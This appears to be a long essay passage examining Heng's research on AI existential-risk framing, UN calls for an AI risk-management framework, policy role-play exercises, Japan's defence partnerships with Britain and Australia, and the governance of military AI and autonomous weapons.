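The best experimental evidence on distraction concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, along with 1,500 in Britain. Each treatment group saw five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences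 in style would not affect the answers.

Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first experiment, readers also rated AI as more capable of causing these immediate harms. In the second, they rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggested that catastrophe might distract from them. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

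These findings make it hard to argue that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction uses it up. They are weaker evidence about a futures unit, which has a fixed number of staff. An official who spends a month on AI can't spend it on vaccines, however worried she is about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The published results also compare AI's dangers only with one another, not with pandemics, which worried Heng's British contact.

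*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment that draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made people worry more about extinction. Even if the talk did add to the hype, that would not mean anyone neglected present harms as a result. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract governments.

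AI and pandemics also overlap. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that AI can amplify risks in the life sciences. A government worried about an engineered virus might therefore want its AI and health officials in the same meeting. The British official's point still holds for natural outbreaks, but it is mainly about how to divide time and money, and removing the word "existential" from a report on AI would not move any staff to pandemic planning.

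### What governments and the UN now say

Heng wrote in 2024 that futures units may identify serious threats from AI, but government documents do not usually label them as existential or global catastrophic risks. He gives no footnote or count for this, but it is an informed impression, since he had interviewed British and Singaporean officials over more than a year. Lee's remark on climate change does not refute it, because a prime minister may use a word in a speech that civil servants keep out of their papers.

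The statement fits the United Nations less well. Heng noted in 2023 that reports commissioned by the UN were already using the term "existential risk" for technologies such as AI. In September 2025 speakers at the Security Council said that the misuse of AI could pose an existential threat to humanity, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. A year later Guterres listed "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Few people think inequality could end the human race, so Guterres was using the word more loosely than the researchers at Cambridge do. If the label covers every grave problem, officials can no longer use it to identify the ones that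 allow no recovery.

allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres called on governments at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on November 23 to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need help implementing these. He wanted governments to develop the framework within a year and to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

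Guterres had used the existential label in September to argue for urgency, and two months later he described the work in ordinary terms, as testing and oversight. An alarming label can evidently be combined with a manageable list of tasks. It is not yet clear whether the combination is effective, since governments have so far received only a call to start talking. A secretary-general also has different needs from a ministry's futures unit, because he has to win leaders' attention and has no department to run.

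Many more leaders at the UN now raise concerns about AI, but this doesn't show whether they still consider catastrophe "low-probability". In 2026, 135 of them raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). They may have been thinking of jobs or disinformation. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in July that there was no guarantee the technology would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), but such harm could still be unlikely. The British official was writing in August 2023, and colleagues in London may have changed their minds since.

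The phrase was doubtful even then. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent. Nobody can check such a figure, but no government would call a 5 percent chance of losing its whole population low. Avin and colleagues also point out that before 2020 a pandemic seemed remote to most people, which officials might remember when they cite pandemics as a more sensible concern than AI.

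### Naming extinction, and rehearsing the alternatives

The case for naming extinction openly is that officials need to know they may not get a second chance. After most disasters, a government can hold an inquiry and do better next time, but with a risk of extinction it has to act before the evidence is complete. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the earlier version of the essay on risk assessment, argues against a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present risks. It suggests that we should care about both, and about the connections between them. As its title suggests, the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it needs to be for us to take it seriously.

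This is the precautionary principle again, and Heng's study of Iraq shows how badly it can go. The Bush administration also accepted a low standard of evidence because it feared a catastrophe. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to tests of powerful models or a few days of planning, but a war or a permanent ban on a useful technology needs much better evidence. Officials should therefore hear plainly that some researchers fear extinction, how uncertain the estimates are, and what a modest first step would be. Heng's alternative pathways are a good way to organise that discussion, provided that they include the worst one, since omitting it would make the discussion easier but less honest.

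Role-play is the most practical part of Heng's advice, but it has the least evidence behind it. In these exercises, officials might play governments or companies and decide how to respond as AI systems improve and their rivals react. In 2023 Heng wrote that such exercises "may be a useful way forward". A year later he wrote that trainers had already used them. He cites the same 2020 paper both times, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* by Shahar Avin and colleagues, so the firmer wording is not based on a newer study. Heng does not say which officials took part or whether they did anything differently afterwards. Participants in the 2018 workshop were also enthusiastic about games, and one described using a variation of rock-paper-scissors to teach people about stronger passwords, which is a much simpler lesson than how to govern AI.

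Heng's other example is more promising. Kris De Meyer of University College London helped develop *Shutdown!*, an interactive scenario that lets Britain's Cabinet Office explore how the public would respond to a national blackout. It addresses a definite question, and the answers could change an emergency plan. An exercise on AI could be just as specific. At Bridgetown someone asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and she said yes. Her officials could hold an afternoon exercise to find out which hospitals, banks and ministries would stop working if she used it.

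## Japan's defence partnerships and the question of military AI

Much of Heng's research in Tokyo concerns Japan's military ties with Britain, Australia and other partners. This research comes closer to questions about weapons than the rest of his later work, though he studies exercises and treaties rather than technology.

### What joint exercises are for

After 1945 Japan relied mainly on the United States for its security. In 2016 British Typhoon fighters became the first non-American forces to exercise in Japanese airspace, and in 2018 British soldiers became the first non-American troops to exercise on Japanese soil. In 2021 the French army held its first ground exercises in Japan, and a British carrier group sailed there on its first deployment to the region.

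In *Shaping the Indo-Pacific?*, Heng (2021) gives Japanese lobbying much of the credit for bringing the Europeans to the region, though they also had their own reasons, including trade, sea lanes and worry about China. In June 2021 Nobuo Kishi became the first Japanese defence minister to address the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and he asked EU members to "visibly increase" their military presence.

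Heng calls Japan's purpose "shaping". He takes the idea from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers, who used the term "milieu goals" for a state's efforts to improve its surroundings. In 2013 the Japanese government said it wanted to improve the region's security environment and prevent direct threats from emerging. Its ways of doing this include exercises with Europeans and the navy's annual long-range voyage, in which a helicopter carrier and its escorts visit ports and train with partners for months.

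This looks a lot like the risk management Heng described in his thesis, since Japan is acting on its surroundings before a danger takes shape. He also writes that old assumptions about facing a clearly defined enemy, such as the Soviet Union, need updating. But he uses Wolfers to explain shaping and doesn't apply his own theory of war. That may be wise, because China is an identifiable actor with forces that analysts can count, which makes it closer to a threat than to a risk by his definitions. Still, what China will do with those forces is uncertain, and Japan also wants to keep trading with it.

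Heng offered a second explanation in 2021, after interviewing British and Japanese officials. He argued that the two countries trained together so closely, without a formal alliance or a common enemy they had agreed to deter, in order to reassure each other. Britain worried about its standing in the world after leaving the European Union, Japan worried about its dangerous neighbourhood, and each used diplomacy and exercises to ease the other's concern. This explains why governments might find the exercises worthwhile even if China took no notice. However, officials who arrange exercises have good reason to say that they worked, which weakens the evidence, and a government can feel reassured without being any safer.

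Heng acknowledges that the visits might do little in a war. A carrier group far from home would face poor odds against Chinese weapons designed to keep ships away. The two patrol vessels Britain stationed in the region are better suited to policing illegal fishing and smuggling. In July 2021, only one of the Royal Navy's Type 45 destroyers was operational. The danger of nuclear escalation would make European governments hesitate, and none has given Japan a security guarantee like America's.

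Heng therefore leaves open whether the exercises change China's calculations. If China never attacks, nobody will be able to say whether the exercises helped prevent it. The "non-events" in his theory of war raise the same problem.

The partners also differ over how openly to talk about China. The head of the French navy said the 2021 landing exercise was meant to send China a message. A Japanese colonel spoke of peace and stability, and the defence ministry's press releases did not mention China as a target. Germany planned to send its frigate to Shanghai on the same voyage as its visit to Japan. Vagueness makes sense if the aim is to shape the region while keeping China as a customer, but it is less helpful for deterrence, which works better when the other side knows what it would face.

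In *Connecting the Atlantic-Pacific* (2025), Heng describes the purposes of exercises more broadly than before, separating "hard" goals from "softer" ones. The hard goals include deterrence, reassurance, access to bases and interoperability (the ability of different forces to work together). The softer ones are building a regional order and bringing partners' views of threats closer. His examples range from goodwill sailings by Japan and Germany to Pitch Black, a large air exercise in Australia that has become a focus for European air forces operating far from home. He also considers who takes the initiative in these partnerships and the legal and logistical work they require.

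The distinction is useful because an exercise can achieve one goal and fail at another. For example, two air forces may learn to refuel each other's planes, and confirm during the exercise that they can do it, without deterring anyone.

### Agreements short of an alliance

Regular exercises are easier if governments agree in advance how foreign troops may enter and operate. Japan and Australia signed a Reciprocal Access Agreement for this purpose in 2022. According to The Diplomat's *A New Era for Australia-Japan Cooperation* (2024), it was Japan's first defence treaty since its 1960 security treaty with the United States. Britain signed a similar agreement with Japan in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would let each country deploy forces in the other and plan larger, more complex exercises. The Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, noted that he mentioned deployments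 as well as exercises, so the agreement might be used for more than training.

Heng and Nanae Baldauff examined such arrangements in *Evaluating Japan's defense cooperation agreements* (2024). They saw that Japan was signing a growing number of agreements but that nobody had a systematic way to judge what these achieved. They drew up a matrix of "key performance indicators", a term from business management, and used it to assess how far the agreements had transformed Japan's relations with Australia and Britain. As in his theory of war, Heng prefers a list of questions that apply to any case.

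Measuring defence cooperation is a sensible check on official enthusiasm. In 2021 Britain's defence secretary said the defence relationship with Japan was the closest it had been in a century, a claim that is hard to assess without an agreed measure. Indicators can show whether two armed forces are doing more together, but it is much harder to show that their cooperation makes war less likely.

Analysts disagree about whether Britain and Japan are becoming allies. In 2021 Heng thought talk of reviving their 1902 alliance was premature. In 2024 he and Baldauff still described the agreements as Japan's alternative to adding formal alliances beyond the one it has with the United States. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that the agreements between Britain and Japan could together give the impression of an alliance, and calls for Britain to be clear about its obligations.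 Heng's view is safer on the narrow point of whether the two countries are allies, because permission to send troops does not commit either country to fight. The distinction may matter less to Chinese planners, who have to allow for the presence of British forces in either case.

*Shaping the Indo-Pacific?* does not discuss AI, unmanned systems or joint weapons development, and the abstracts of the 2024 and 2025 articles do not mention them. In December 2022, a year after *Shaping the Indo-Pacific?* appeared, Britain, Japan and Italy announced their plan to build a fighter aircraft together.

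### Military AI in Japan and its neighbours

Heng has spoken about AI more often than he has written about it. KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, lists eight of his conference talks from 2019 to 2022 with AI in their titles, including "Managing security risks of AI" and "Geopolitical Competition and AI", both from 2019. Most came from a project on the international governance of new information technology and biotechnology, led by Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo. Some of the talks may have discussed weapons, but the titles alone are not enough to tell. No publication by Heng devoted to military AI or autonomous weapons was found.

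In December 2020 Heng wrote "AI and the technology paradox", a comment for the Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk at the National University of Singapore. According to IPUR (2021), he reviewed Japan's response to COVID-19, asked how societies can adopt technologies such as AI without leaving people behind, and stressed communication that suits the local culture.

Among other writers on military AI in Asia, Teeratanabodee (2022) found in *Military AI Governance in East Asia* that China, Japan and South Korea were all pursuing military AI while their rules for AI remained mostly civilian. Japan's defence procurement agency was reportedly working with Hitachi on a system to identify suspicious ships by comparing vessel and satellite data, but the economy ministry's January 2022 report on governing AI did not discuss defence. South Korea had already put armed sentry robots along its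 border with the North, which, according to some reports, could act autonomously. China had gone further on rules by submitting a paper to the United Nations in December 2021 on regulating military uses of AI. Teeratanabodee thought Japan and South Korea needed rules of their own before they could work with partners on military AI.

Japan's defence ministry has since acted on this, issuing guidelines in June 2025 for research on military equipment that uses AI. The defence budget for fiscal 2026 includes only 2 billion yen, about 13 million dollars, to begin introducing AI in the navy, according to RIPS's *EAMS monthly column* (2026). The column argues that AI will matter more for watching the seabed because Japan can't match China's spending on ships and equipment.

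The talks on autonomous weapons concern machines that can select and attack a target without human intervention. In a December 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Mei Ching Liu points out that this working definition could cover weapons Southeast Asian states already own. Vietnam's frigates, for example, carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles at close range. Indonesia and Malaysia have shown interest in loitering munitions, which are drones that wait over an area and then dive onto a target.

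Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore were then the only Southeast Asian states that were full parties to the convention under which the talks take place. The Philippines supported a legally binding agreement, but in September 2025 it did not join a statement by Brazil and others calling for negotiations to start. Singapore backed a more cautious statement with Australia, Britain and Canada. Thailand, an observer, joined the call for negotiations after a border conflict with Cambodia in which armed drones did damage.

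The United Nations discussions began in 2013, and Guterres had urged governments to adopt a legally binding agreement by 2026. Liu wrote that if they decided against one, a political declaration could still influence how states behave and help lead to a later treaty.

### From drones to autonomous weapons

The nearest link between Heng's theory and these weapons comes from his former supervisor, Coker, who wrote in *War & The Risk Society* (2017) that "the ultimate risk management weapon is the drone". The research institute of Japan's defence ministry published the essay in the proceedings of a forum on war history.

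Coker argues that every weapon has a social history and suits the society that makes it. The machine gun suited an industrial age because it brought mass production to killing. The drone suits a society that is anxious about casualties and reluctant to commit itself. He says governments placed more than 110 restrictions on their troops in Afghanistan, about 70 percent of which affected operations. A drone lets such governments use force without putting their own people in danger. It can also watch a place for a very long time, and Coker thinks this surveillance sometimes replaces strategy.

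Like Heng, Coker compares counter-terrorism with crime control. He thinks Western governments turned to drone strikes after losing faith in nation-building and regime change, much as police forces had lost faith in reforming offenders. He worries about where prediction may lead, and writes that the algorithm, not the policeman, now determines "probable cause".

This is sharp social criticism, but the evidence for it is thin. Coker doesn't compare countries with and without drones, or show that any government would have held back without them. A remotely piloted drone also leaves a person to decide whether to fire, which an autonomous weapon may not. Heng's theory still raises some useful questions about autonomous weapons, though these are inferences from it and not positions he has taken.

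Military AI raises the question of whether lower risk to a country's own soldiers makes force easier to choose. In Heng's account, leaders go to war when they judge that inaction is more dangerous than action, so anything that makes action safer should make them more willing to use force. Suppose a government fears an attack that would kill 1,000 people and expects to lose 50 soldiers in a raid to prevent it. If it counts only those lives, the raid makes sense when it lowers the chance of the attack by more than 5 percentage points. If the government sends machines and expects to lose only 5 soldiers, the threshold falls to half a percentage point.

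Nobody can measure a difference of half a percentage point in the chance of a terrorist attack, and leaders who want to act could easily persuade themselves that it exists. The calculation also leaves out the people the raid might kill on the other side, and a frightened government might ignore them too. But a country that loses a machine may feel less pressure to retaliate than one that loses a pilot, so autonomous weapons could either increase or reduce the risk of escalation. This temptation also existed before autonomous weapons, since NATO fought from the air over Kosovo in 1999.

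The precautionary principle raises the question of how much evidence a strike requires, because a government that strikes early will sometimes hit harmless people or places. With an autonomous weapon, someone has to decide before the mission what level of certainty is required for it to fire. An engineer or a commander might set that level months earlier, without knowing whom the weapon will encounter. By contrast, the 2003 invasion of Iraq at least followed a public argument about whether the evidence was good enough.

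The concern applies much less to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. An incoming missile is a threat in Heng's strict sense, and the crew may have only seconds to respond. Using a loitering munition to search for people who might be dangerous is much closer to risk management, and rules that treat the two weapons alike would miss this difference.

It is also unclear when a government would stop. The patrols over Iraq's no-fly zones went on for more than a decade, and commanders had to rest, replace and sometimes worry about the pilots. If machines flew such patrols, a government would have one less reason to ask whether they were still necessary.
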